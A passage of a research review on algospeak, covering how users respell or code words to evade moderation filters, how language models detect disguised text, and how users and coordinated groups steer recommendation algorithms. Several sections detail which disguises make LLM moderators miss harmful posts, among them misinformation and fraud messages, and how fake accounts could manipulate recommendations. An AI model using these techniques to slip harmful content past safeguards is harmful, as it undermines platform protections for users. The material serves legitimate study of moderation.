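| Black (45) | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Asian (45) | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed or multiple (21) | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Black and white respondents reported removals at about the same rate, but Black respondents were more likely to suspect suppression. TikTok may prefer to suppress some users' posts quietly rather than remove them, or those users may have more reason to be suspicious when a post does badly. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and its numbers are small (20% of 45 people is only nine).

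Disabled respondents were more likely to report both removal and suppression, even after the researchers controlled for whether respondents posted on sensitive topics. Bisexual respondents reported removals about twice as often as straight respondents (22.2% against 11.5%), but only two of the 44 gay respondents reported any.

Beliefs about suppression also spread to people who haven't experienced it. Non-binary respondents were more convinced than men that TikTok's algorithm censored posts about social justice, although none of them reported having such a post removed. People who hear that someone else's post was removed may start altering words before any of their own posts are removed.

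The survey's published results cover experiences and beliefs, not who alters posts. Its first author describes a later paper on that question in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (mxeddie, 2025), a blog post that mainly objects to writing "grape" for "rape". That paper used a survey and a statistical model to compare people's motivations, and found that the subject of the post mattered most. People altered words when posting about subjects they believed TikTok moderated. For some groups, particularly Black users, altering words was also a chance to be creative with language.

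Identity can still indirectly affect how often people alter words, because it affects what they post about. In the UK survey, 55% of transgender respondents had posted about the experiences of a minority, compared with 12.7% of other respondents. Even if both groups altered words equally often when discussing that subject, transgender users would alter words more often overall.

Laws can also lead platforms to restrict some subjects. *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame* (Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the restrictions on sex educators partly to FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law against sex trafficking that has had much wider effects on sexual expression. An educator who writes "seggs" instead of "sex" may be responding to a company's caution about that law as much as to a crude filter.

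### Altered captions in 200,000 film recaps

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted altered words in Chinese film recaps instead of relying on self-reports, as interviews and surveys do. In these short videos, a narrator retells a film's plot, often including killing and crime, and creators show the narration as captions. The soundtrack usually keeps the original word, so an altered caption is easy to spot.

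Zhao collected 200,913 recaps from 96 YouTube channels, each with at least 1,000 videos. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers.

The captions are part of the picture, so Zhao used software to read them from the video. Zhao then used a version of the language model GPT-4o, trained on 20 extra examples, to find Latin letters in place of Chinese characters and suggest the original words. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for instance, the creator replaced the second character of *jingling*, "elf", with the letter L. Zhao checked the suggestions by hand and kept 2,067 altered terms.

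This method leaves out emoji, sound-alike characters and words that creators dropped, so the counts are minimums. About 80% of the channels had altered at least one word, and about 15% of the videos contained an alteration. The table shows how often creators altered the words in Zhao's dictionary for 8 of the 15 subjects.

| Subject | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
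| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.6% |
| "First", "most" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

Across all 15 subjects, creators altered the dictionary's words only about 2.7% of the time. The dictionary contains only words that somebody had altered at least once, so the rate is low even for words that some creators evidently thought risky. A minority of creators did much of the altering, and about 30% of channels altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

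Alongside words about killing and drugs, the list includes "first" and "most", which Zhao traces to a Chinese advertising law that forbids absolute claims such as "the best". Platforms enforce the law against sellers, and recap creators apparently apply it to film plots, where "first" may only describe the order of events.

Douyin has told creators that much of this altering of words is unnecessary. Its vice president, Liang Li, said the restrictions applied only to online selling, and that it was a rumour that people must write *mi*, "rice", when they mean money. Douyin also says it can recognise sensitive words in altered form. If both statements are true, altering a word doesn't help, whether or not the word is allowed.

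Zhao argues that creators keep altering their posts because they don't trust the platform. They have seen other people penalised, or watched their own view counts jump around, and changing a letter takes little effort. This fits the interviews with TikTok creators, but Zhao inferred the motive from captions and public statements without asking the people who wrote them.

To learn what creators might be afraid of, Zhao also ran a sample of captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check text before posting. Violence and the advertising law were common reasons for the tools' warnings. But the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words creators had altered, and produced about 4,000 warnings about words creators had left unchanged. If the tools reflect what creators believe, creators agree on little beyond the general subjects to avoid.

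Zhao expected creators to be more careful in videos with a paid promotion because they had more to lose, but the alteration rate in the 498 such videos was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar videos. Creators did alter "first", "most" and similar words more often in sponsored videos than in others the same channels posted the same day (3.0% versus 2.2%), perhaps because they took the warnings about advertising seriously. Channels showed no clear change after their first promotion, so there is little evidence that sponsorship itself affects how often creators alter words.

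Zhao found all these captions on YouTube, which has different rules from Douyin. The disguises probably remained because creators made the videos for Douyin and uploaded the same files to YouTube. Removing them would have meant editing the picture. The captions use the simplified characters of mainland China, while many of the YouTube titles and descriptions use the traditional characters common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Zhao argues that when people post one video everywhere, the strictest platform has the most influence on its wording.

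That is plausible, but Zhao did not test it. Comparing these creators with similar ones who post only on YouTube would help, since the YouTube-only creators should alter fewer words if Douyin is the cause. Zhao also could not determine whether YouTube demotes videos that contain the original words. If it does, some creators may have kept the altered words on purpose.

The dictionary contains hardly any variants of Xi Jinping's name or of words for LGBTQ subjects. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects because the penalties are too severe, though recaps of foreign films also have little reason to mention Xi. Either way, a count of altered words can only include subjects that people still discuss, so it would miss any that everyone was too frightened to mention.

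### Rewording after a visible block

Creators on TikTok and Douyin often have to guess which word caused a problem. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces the blocked part of a chat message with hash signs, so the sender can see what was blocked and try again within seconds.

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) covers 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, extracted from recordings of public chat in four games in 2024 and 2025. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 of them, about 4%. The researchers also read 12,612 messages by 94 users whose messages Roblox had masked repeatedly.

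When the filter blocked a message, these users often changed its spelling, rephrased it or split it over several messages, then sent it again. Some tried one version after another to find out what the filter would allow. This evidence is more direct than the TikTok interviews because the researchers could see each block and the attempt that followed.

Kaushik and Hasan's study doesn't show how most Roblox users behave, because it included only people with at least seven masked messages, which left out anyone who gave up after one block. The researchers also saw the chat only after Roblox had masked it, so they had to infer the blocked words from the messages that followed.

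Much of what got through was harmful, including bullying, sexual messages and attempts to get children's personal details. But Roblox blocks personal details no matter who sends them, so a child who wants to tell a friend their name may reword a message just as an adult with bad intentions would. Kaushik and Hasan examined messages in blocks of 50 because a line that looks innocent alone can be part of an attempt to gain a child's trust.

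### The same disguises in harmful posts

Extremists used coded language long before TikTok existed. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. In 2016, after Jigsaw announced the project that led to Perspective API, users of the message board 4chan began replacing racist and antisemitic slurs with the names of technology companies. They reasoned that Google could not easily block the word "Google". Writing "accountant" for "sex worker" works the same way, because the substitute is too common to ban.

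People who spread health misinformation or encourage self-harm have done the same. In 2021 some anti-vaccine groups on Facebook changed their names to "Dance Party" or something similar, and "swimmers" became a code word for vaccinated people. Klug and Yurechko's list of algospeak includes both "swimmers" and "le$bean". Instagram users who promoted eating disorders respelled their hashtags when the platform restricted the originals.

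A filter therefore can't treat an altered word as proof of bad intent. Even if it treated the word only as a warning sign, most of the posts it flagged could be harmless, because violations are rare. Suppose 1% of a million posts break the rules, and altered words appear in 20% of those posts and 5% of the harmless ones. Although altered words are four times as common in violations, they appear in 2,000 violations and 49,500 harmless posts, so 96% of the posts that contain them are harmless.

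A moderator who decodes a word may still not know how the writer is using it. Someone who writes "unalive", like someone who writes "kill", may be describing a film, asking for help or telling another person to die. To tell which, the moderator has to read the rest of the post and perhaps the conversation around it. The number 88, which neo-Nazis use to mean "Heil Hitler", may not be code at all, because it can also be a birth year or, in China, a wish for good luck.

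Some people disguise a word to stop hostile strangers from finding their posts through search, rather than to hide from software. Others use a symbol that is older than the filters. Palestinians used the watermelon, which has the colours of their flag, as a protest symbol decades before it became an emoji.

People targeted by coded abuse sometimes adopt the code themselves. In 2016, antisemitic Twitter users put triple brackets around the names of Jewish journalists to single them out for abuse, and ordinary searches ignored the punctuation. Many Jewish users and their supporters responded by putting the brackets around their own names. A filter that flagged every name in triple brackets would have caught both the harassers and the people protesting against them.

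## The trade-off between evading a filter and being understood

A disguised post can fail because the filter still recognises it or because readers no longer understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of this trade-off. As a writer alters more of a message, a filter becomes less likely to detect its meaning, but fewer readers can work it out.

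### Two S-shaped curves

In the model, the first few alterations hardly affect comprehension. It then falls steeply, and levels off near zero once almost nobody can follow. A logistic function with two parameters describes this S-shaped curve:

U(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

U(d) is the share of readers who understand the message, d is the amount of alteration, such as the number of altered words, and e is a constant, about 2.718. β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply comprehension falls around that point. If β is 4 and α is 1.5, 95% of readers understand a message with two altered words, 50% with four, and 5% with six.

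Fillies and colleagues define the Majority Understandable Modulation point as the amount of alteration, or "modulation", beyond which most readers can no longer follow most of what people are saying. For each message, they find the smallest amount of alteration at which fewer than half the readers understand it, then average these amounts over many messages. The result depends on the audience as well as on how the text is altered, because one group of readers may know a code that another has never seen.

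The chance that the filter detects the message, D(d), follows a similar curve with its own midpoint and steepness. A writer who wants to reach the most people would choose the amount of alteration, d, that maximises U × (1 − D), the share of readers who understand the message multiplied by the chance that the filter misses it.

Suppose comprehension reaches its half-way point at four altered words and detection at two, with α at 1.5 for both. The writer does best by altering three words. At that point 82% of readers understand the message and the filter misses 82% of such messages, so the product is 67%. If the half-way points are swapped, three altered words is still the best choice, but the product is only 3%. The disguise therefore works well only if it takes fewer altered words to evade the filter than to confuse readers.

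### Seven language models as filters and readers

To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 English sentences of Covid-19 misinformation. A researcher made 35 versions of each sentence by altering one to five words in each of seven ways, including respellings, emoji and code words. Seven language models then judged whether each of the 700 versions was misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the altered words.

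With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, half the statements escaped detection when they contained about 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words. But when a statement contained a single code word, the model restored the original only about 40% of the time. Comprehension therefore fell well before detection did, so a writer could become hard to understand and still be caught.

Common respellings, such as a number in place of a letter, had much less effect. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of statements with five respelled words and could restore most of the words. A spelling like "le$bean" may get past a word list, but this result suggests it offers little protection from a language model.

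Across the seven models, detection fell significantly as alterations increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, and comprehension fell significantly in 33. The evidence for both declines is fairly good, but there are several reasons to distrust the exact thresholds.

The detection and comprehension tasks are hard to compare. A model could flag a statement because of the words the researcher had not altered, but to pass the comprehension test it had to restore the altered words almost exactly. A human reader can get the gist without doing that. None of the 700 statements was harmless, so a model that called everything misinformation would also have had a perfect detection score.

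The study also used language models in place of human readers throughout, and Fillies and colleagues say that experiments with people are still needed. The researcher's code words were new to the models, whereas many TikTok users already know that "accountant" can mean a sex worker, so the 40% figure is closer to what happens when someone sees a code for the first time.

Some of the curves also fitted badly. Each had only six data points, including the unaltered sentences. For one kind of respelling, the detection curve for GPT-4o-mini fitted worse than a flat line would have. Three comprehension curves put the half-way point below zero alterations, which is impossible. The models Mistral and Qwen had identical comprehension thresholds to four decimal places for five of the seven alteration types, so there may be an error in the data or the fitting. The figure of 2.7 code words is also uncertain,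 because an appendix gives 3.7 for the same model and task.

The experiment covered one topic in one language, and all seven models are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer tests give a better idea of what current models can read.

### How well newer models read disguised text

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on Chinese characters that had been split into their parts or had parts replaced with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people who saw 572 altered characters without context identified 99% of them correctly. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, judged whole posts before and after alteration. On the altered posts, they got wrong 24% of the decisions they had got right on the originals.

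The people and the models did different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. They still give a strong reason not to treat a model's failure to read something as evidence that people can't read it. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found a similar gap with images, where models that handled clean text almost perfectly did much worse when the text was cut up or overlapped, although people could still read it.

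In Wang and colleagues' test, altering posts raised the rate at which models missed harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they wrongly flagged posts that were harmless or too unclear to judge by 4.7 points. Disguising a harmless post to avoid a wrongful flag could therefore make one more likely.

Part of the problem seems to be that odd-looking text causes the models to make mistakes wherever it appears. The models lost 23% of their correct decisions when Wang and colleagues altered only the words that mattered most to the decision, and 18% when they altered only the surrounding words. Warning a model that the text might contain disguised characters improved results by only one or two points.

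In 27% to 39% of responses, depending on how strictly Wang and colleagues scored the earlier steps, the model recovered the message but misjudged it. The correct judgement was sometimes debatable, since the human labellers often disagreed with each other at first, and even on the original posts the models agreed with the human labels only about 65% of the time in the main text-only test.

Newer models are better at recovering disguised text. *RiskChainBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,600 made-up messages of the kind that direct people to gambling or fraud sites, disguised with emoji, sound-alike words and split characters. To succeed, a model had to restore the whole message exactly and identify its purpose and the web address it pointed to. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of messages, GPT-5.4 on 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten, on 73%. The weakest, Kimi K2.6,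 succeeded on 16%. Every model did better at identifying the web address alone, with success rates from 35% to 95%. How well a platform can read disguised posts could therefore depend heavily on which model it can afford to run on every post.

Both of these tests used disguises that researchers had produced or selected. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,000 real English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, in which two trained annotators marked the coded expressions. Three models judged whether each post contained coded language and picked out the expressions. They did the same for 800 Chinese reviews of restaurants and businesses from Google Maps. The table shows their results when they were given four worked examples but no list of the types of coding to look for.

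| Model | English posts judged correctly | English expressions found | Chinese reviews judged correctly | Chinese expressions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 48% | 58% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80% | 53% | 55% | 9% |

DeepSeek V4 was right about 55% of the Chinese reviews, little better than the 51% a program would score by always answering "not coded". The same program would be right about 55% of the English posts. When Firoozfar and colleagues added descriptions of 11 types of coding to the instructions, all three models improved, reaching 83% to 84% on the English posts. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded expressions in English, up from 48%, but more of the expressions it picked out were wrong.

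These scores measure whether a model detects coded language, which is easier than determining what the language means and whether it breaks a rule. The researchers also used general-purpose models that they hadn't trained on current platform slang. A platform may do better because it has far more examples and can train its own filter.

### What human readers lose

In a TikTok video in January 2023, a man described a sexual assault by saying that he had given a girl "mascara" and that she and a friend had then tried it without his consent. The actor Julia Fox thought he meant make-up and commented that she didn't feel bad for him. She apologised after other users criticised her (Mouriquand, 2023, *What is the #MascaraTrend*).

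"Mascara" could mean a romantic partner, a penis or sexual assault, depending on the post. The hashtag had more than 100 million views, yet many users said they had not known the code until the argument about Julia Fox. Document Journal's *Julia Fox mascara controversy raises questions about algospeak and accessibility* (2023) suggests this is because TikTok's recommendation system shows people videos suited to narrow interests, so a code that fills one person's feed may never appear in another's. The Spinoff's *Mascara and the perils of algospeak* reports that its writer had seen several of the videos and still needed a web search and about 20 minutes of scrolling to understand them.

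A code word may confuse people who see a post, and it may also keep the post from people who search for the ordinary word. After the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, some TikTok users who offered help to people in states that had banned abortion wrote "camping" instead of "abortion". Mouriquand describes this as a way to avoid censorship. But someone who suddenly needs an abortion is likely to search for "abortion", and may not find a post that says only "camping".

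Altered words can also let people bypass search protections. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, searched TikTok for plain and altered versions of several sensitive terms. The plain versions returned no results or, for self-harm, directed the user to a support service, while the altered versions brought up videos. They ran only a handful of searches, nearly four years ago, and TikTok may have fixed the problem since.

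Disguises cause particular trouble for people who rely on software to read. A screen reader, which speaks on-screen text aloud for blind users, may pronounce the symbols in an altered word, much as TikTok's text-to-speech feature turned "le$bean" into "le dollar bean". Document Journal points out that if a creator holds up a sign and never says the word, a blind user may have no way to know what the video is about. The magazine also notes that Fox has said she is autistic, and it quotes an autistic user whose greatest fear was this kind of misunderstanding, in which people mistake a literal reading for cruelty.

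Language learners can miss the meaning of coded posts because a dictionary or translation program gives them the literal meaning. Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected coded Chinese reviews from Google Maps for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, including one that says "newspaper eat". Said quickly, the Chinese for "not tasty" (*bu hao chi*) sounds like *bao chi*, or "newspaper eat". A fluent speaker can recognize the complaint, but the literal translation makes no sense.

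These accounts show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, because nobody counted the readers who were confused or shut out. The harm also depends on whom the writer wanted to reach. Some of the reviewers hid criticism inside apparently positive reviews so that other Chinese speakers would understand it and the business would not. These reviewers don't fit Fillies and colleagues' assumption that a writer wants the largest possible audience.

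### Why insiders can follow heavier coding

People understand each other partly through common ground, the knowledge and experience they know they share. Fillies and colleagues take this idea from the psychologist Herbert Clark. A reader with enough common ground can understand a coded message mostly from earlier posts, shared jokes or the group's usual subject, rather than from its wording.

Common ground raises β, the number of altered words at which half of readers can still follow a message. Suppose β is 4 for a community's members and 1.5 for outsiders, and α is 1.5 for both. Then 82% of members understand a message with three altered words, but only 10% of outsiders do. Members may not notice how hard their posts have become for outsiders to read, since nearly everyone they talk to still understands them.

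In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked a language model, Llama 3.3, to define terms used on an extremist forum, and experts checked the answers. The model got 45% right when it had only the term and a general explanation of in-group language, and 90% when the researchers also described the forum and supplied ten posts containing the term. A newcomer who reads the forum for a while gets similar context.

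Members don't have to learn every new term separately, either. About 40% of the forum's 1,401 confirmed terms contained at least one of seven recurring word parts, so someone who knew the parts could often guess a word they had never seen. De Kock and colleagues think this is one reason the models did better on this forum's language than on a second extremist forum's.

A study of children's slang found a large gap in understanding between insiders and outsiders. *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested 100 expressions used by people born from 2010 onwards. Children scored 98% on basic meaning, parents 68% and professional moderators 72%, according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*. On whether an expression posed a safety risk, children scored 92%, parents 35% and moderators 38%. The four language models tested did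 about as well as the parents.

Most of this slang wasn't meant to evade a filter. The choice of expressions favoured the children, because 24 friends of Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, had helped make it. Still, the moderators' scores suggest that when any platform sends a coded post to a human reviewer, the reviewer may not understand it.

Young people can learn harmful codes in the same way. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to adolescents on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% used coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. The terms had stable meanings that the community recognised, and adolescents may have picked them up from their peers. Stable meanings make a code easier for new members to learn, but they also give platforms time to identify it.

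## How users try to steer recommendation systems

Recommendation systems treat likes, viewing time and comments as signs of what a person enjoys and how popular a post is, and hashtags as signs of what it is about. Users who know this can deliberately influence what they are shown. For example, they can like videos by lesbian creators to see more of them, finish a dull video on a favourite subject, or scroll past a funny one to avoid getting many more like it. This differs from writing "le$bean", which is meant to stop a filter from recognising a word.

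A 2024 experiment suggests that users commonly try to steer recommendation systems. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that such behaviour, "if existent at all", would be fairly limited.

### An experiment with a music player

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. Each person had two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour between groups couldn't come from what it recommended.

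The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither.

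Participants liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs if they had heard that likes mattered, and 6.4 if they had heard that listening time mattered. That is a ratio of about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the system more about their tastes.

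The experiment tests a model adapted from Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. Let Z be a recommended item, B the user's behaviour and U(Z, B) the enjoyment the user gets. A naive user considers only the current item:

choose B to maximise U(Z, B)

A strategic user considers the next T items together:

choose a way of responding that maximises the expected value of U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

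A strategic user considers how they believe the algorithm will use their behaviour to choose later items. For example, a user might value a cat video at 1 now, but expect that watching it will fill the next ten places with cat videos worth 0.4 each, instead of a mixture worth 0.6 each. Watching gives a total of 5 and skipping gives 6, so a strategic user skips the video, while a naive user, who considers only its immediate value, watches it. If only one video is shown, the two behave identically.

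A naive user's likes shouldn't depend on how the algorithm works or on whether recommendations will follow. In the experiment, they depended on both.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the results came from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. First, people changed their behaviour when promised recommendations, even though the promise didn't mention which actions counted. Second, people told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, though their instructions didn't mention likes. Third, the promise led participants under 35 mainly to skip more songs, and older participants to use likes and the player's other controls more. The third reason is the weakest, because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

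Another result fits the theory less well. If people used likes to get better recommendations, information about likes should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. Some participants may have been following instructions or acting on habits formed on Spotify.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in daily life. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic varied widely between them. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted some people to report it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Another clicked "like" on YouTube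 videos they disliked to stay unpredictable.

This makes likes harder for a platform to interpret. If likes go up after a company changes its algorithm, users may be enjoying the new recommendations, or they may be trying to correct them. The experiment doesn't show whether such corrections work, because the participants' actions didn't affect which songs they heard during the sessions.

### Why people with unusual tastes may exaggerate them

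For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that nearly 60% did something to shape their feeds. When asked what they would watch to get more sports videos, most chose clips about beard-cutting or weight loss. More than half the participants based such choices on what they thought of as men's or women's interests.

The researchers then used a mathematical model to study who has the most reason to behave this way. In the model, the system shows a new user various kinds of video during a trial period, records what the user watches, and then chooses one kind to recommend. "Minority" in the model means people with less common tastes, whether or not they belong to a minority in any other sense.

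The paper's main example has three kinds of video: majority, minority and mainstream. Majority users like all majority videos, most mainstream videos and no minority videos. Minority users like no majority videos, but suppose they like 90% of each of the other two kinds. Watching a liked video is worth 1, watching a disliked one is worth −1, and the recommendations after the trial count twice as much as the trial itself. The system recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched at least one of them or has watched nothing at all. Everyone else gets majority videos.

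The trial is so short that a minority user who watches everything they like will watch an average of only 0.3 mainstream videos and 0.3 minority videos. They have a 26% chance of watching at least one mainstream video and a 74% chance of watching no minority videos. Both happen 19% of the time, and the system then misclassifies them as a majority user.

| Minority user's result | Watches everything they like | Skips mainstream videos |
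|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment during the trial | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of correct classification | 81% | 100% |
| Expected enjoyment afterwards | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| Total | 2.05 | 2.10 |

Minority users therefore do slightly better by avoiding mainstream videos they would enjoy. Majority users have no reason to avoid these videos, because watching them leads the system to recommend what they want.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users in this example would watch minority videos they dislike. That doesn't follow from the rule above, since a user who skips mainstream videos is already classified correctly. It can follow from a stricter rule under which the system recommends minority videos only to people who have watched at least one. A minority user who also watched the disliked 10% would then lose 0.033 during the trial and gain about 0.044 afterwards.

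When many members of a group exaggerate, the system learns an exaggerated picture of the group, and a member who watches honestly becomes harder to recognise. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member would be at least as well off if the others in their group stopped, but no member can make the others stop by stopping alone.

People with less common tastes have some reason to worry about misclassification. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (2023) tested five recommendation algorithms on data in which women and older people were minorities. On average, the algorithms misjudged those users' tastes more than other people's. Haupt and colleagues suggest that a platform could promise to ignore mainstream viewing. Users would then have no reason to avoid mainstream videos, but the system would have less evidence about each user.

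The model assumes that users know the system's rule. Real users have only folk theories about it, so some may be avoiding videos they like and gaining nothing by it.

### Steering to protect an identity

Some users also see the feed as a judgement about who they are. TikTok users interviewed by Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) wanted the feed to reflect how they saw themselves, and felt that their behaviour could influence whether it did.

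Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users about how the platform treats social identities. The researchers used the term "Identity Strainer Theory" for the belief that the algorithm holds back posts associated with some identities and lets others through. Participants changed what they did on TikTok so that its picture of them would fit how they saw themselves. They also resisted what they regarded as suppression, alone and with others. Some engaged with posts they thought TikTok was holding back, to get them recommended to more people.

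The interviews are evidence that users hold these beliefs, but not that suppression happens. Liking more posts by Black creators may also fail to help those creators if the system uses the likes only to infer the user's taste and adjust that user's feed.

Being recognised as a member of a group can also limit a creator. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* extends the strainer theory through interviews with ten Black femme creators, who described TikTok fitting them into narrow stereotypes. A creator who emphasises signs of their identity to reach the right audience may find it harder to reach anyone with posts about other subjects.

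### Protest videos that looked like shopping

In January 2025, soon after the Trump administration announced mass deportations, TikTok users began posting about "cute winter boots". The phrase plays on the boots' use on ice and the name of ICE, the US agency that carries out immigration raids. It let users refer to the agency without naming it, and was also meant to get their posts recommended. Tubefilter (2025) explained that TikTok has a large shopping business, and that users mentioned clothing because the algorithm seemed to favour things people could buy.

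A creator who posts about urban planning said in User Mag's *TikTok's 'cute winter boots' trend explained* that "what the algorithm likes is products." Many of the trend's videos linked to TikTok's shop, which sold items including protective gear and *Night*, Elie Wiesel's book about the Holocaust. Axios' *People are using TikTok to track ICE raids* (2025) also reports that users described the code words as a way to increase reach, and one creator told San Diego Magazine that posts with the hashtag got more likes and comments.

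That creator may have the numbers right but be mistaken about what caused them. People who recognised the phrase may have liked and commented because they supported the protest, and videos with more likes and comments tend to rank higher. Viewers may also have searched for the hashtag once it became famous. None of these reports describes a test of matched videos with and without the boots.

The phrase did not hide the videos from the authorities. The Virginia Fusion Center, which shares intelligence among police agencies, explained it in a bulletin. Some influencers on X had said the phrase was code for arming people or attacking officers, and the bulletin called those claims largely speculative.

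In August 2025, when Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., and deployed the National Guard there, users who feared that platforms would suppress posts about protests began calling them "music festivals". One creator announced a trip to the city's "music festivals" with the hashtags "music", "dance" and "musicfestival". Axios' *Music festival* (2025) found no evidence that platforms were suppressing posts about the protests, and noted that TikTok's rules don't forbid such posts. In 2020, Black creators had accused TikTok of suppressing videos about Black Lives Matter, citing a drop in views, according to the Daily Dot.

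Hashtags chosen for reach can also backfire. If a concert hashtag leads the system to show a protest video to people who like concerts, and they scroll past it, the system may predict less interest from everyone else. The linguist Adam Aleksic told Axios that users were "performing for the algorithmic idea of what will work". Users may do this even when they are wrong about what works.

BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that when people act on their beliefs about an algorithm, they end up shaping it, whether or not the beliefs are right. If thousands of people put "boots" in protest videos and like one another's posts, a system that learns from engagement may start to favour videos that mention boots, even if it hadn't before.

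### Groups that act together

A group's likes might change what strangers see, though one person's rarely do. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied how fans could promote a little-known song by each adding it to one of their playlists. They used a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had released and trained it on a public collection of Spotify playlists. The model learns which songs tend to follow which.

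Where the simulated fans placed the song mattered more than how many playlists they altered. When they all put it in the same early position, such as first or sixth, the model never recommended it. When they put it straight after the rarest song in each playlist, the model recommended it up to 25 times as often as the number of altered playlists would suggest. That was about 40 times the figure for an average song that appeared equally often. Few songs follow a rare song in the data, so even one added example can strongly affect what the model recommends next.

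A group of coordinated fans who altered 0.025% of playlists could get a song recommended for about 0.6% of other playlists. Fans who put the song in random positions had no effect when they altered 0.02% of playlists, and at 0.2% they had a much smaller effect than the coordinated fans. The coordinated fans need to know which songs are rare, but public streaming counts worked nearly as well as full information for a group with 1% of the playlists.

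Groups can also try to help people whose tastes differ from their own. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided posts to influence other people's feeds. Users have organised such campaigns for Black Lives Matter and, on TikTok, for books by marginalised authors.

Fedorova and colleagues model a system that summarises users' tastes as a limited number of patterns and discards the weakest. A small group's unusual tastes form a weak pattern, so the system recommends popular items to the group instead. If enough mainstream users engage with a niche item, they can make the pattern strong enough for the system to keep. If they engage too much, the system wrongly classifies them as fans of it and their own recommendations get worse.

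A test on data from the book site Goodreads produced the expected improvement for readers of niche books, with little loss of accuracy overall. But it simulated a campaign joined by 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, far more than a real campaign could recruit. Under the model, such a protest can also benefit the company, because the extra likes and comments count as engagement.

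Both studies measured effects on recommendations in simulations. They show that collective steering can work, but not that any real campaign has increased a post's reach. Deezer or TikTok could also detect a campaign and discount it.

People with worse aims can use the same methods. Someone with thousands of fake accounts doesn't need to persuade any fans, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that already popular artists could use the playlist technique to increase their advantage. A platform would have trouble blocking the fake accounts without also blocking real fans who coordinate, because each participant's playlist changes by only one song.

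## Why adapting costs some groups more than others

A creator who writes "le$bean" spends time on the edit and may lose readers who don't understand it. The change is worthwhile only if the extra reach outweighs the lost time and readers. Strategic classification is the mathematical study of this kind of choice. It models people who can change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, but only with some effort or loss. In moderation, the features are whatever the classifier uses to score a post, such as its words and images.

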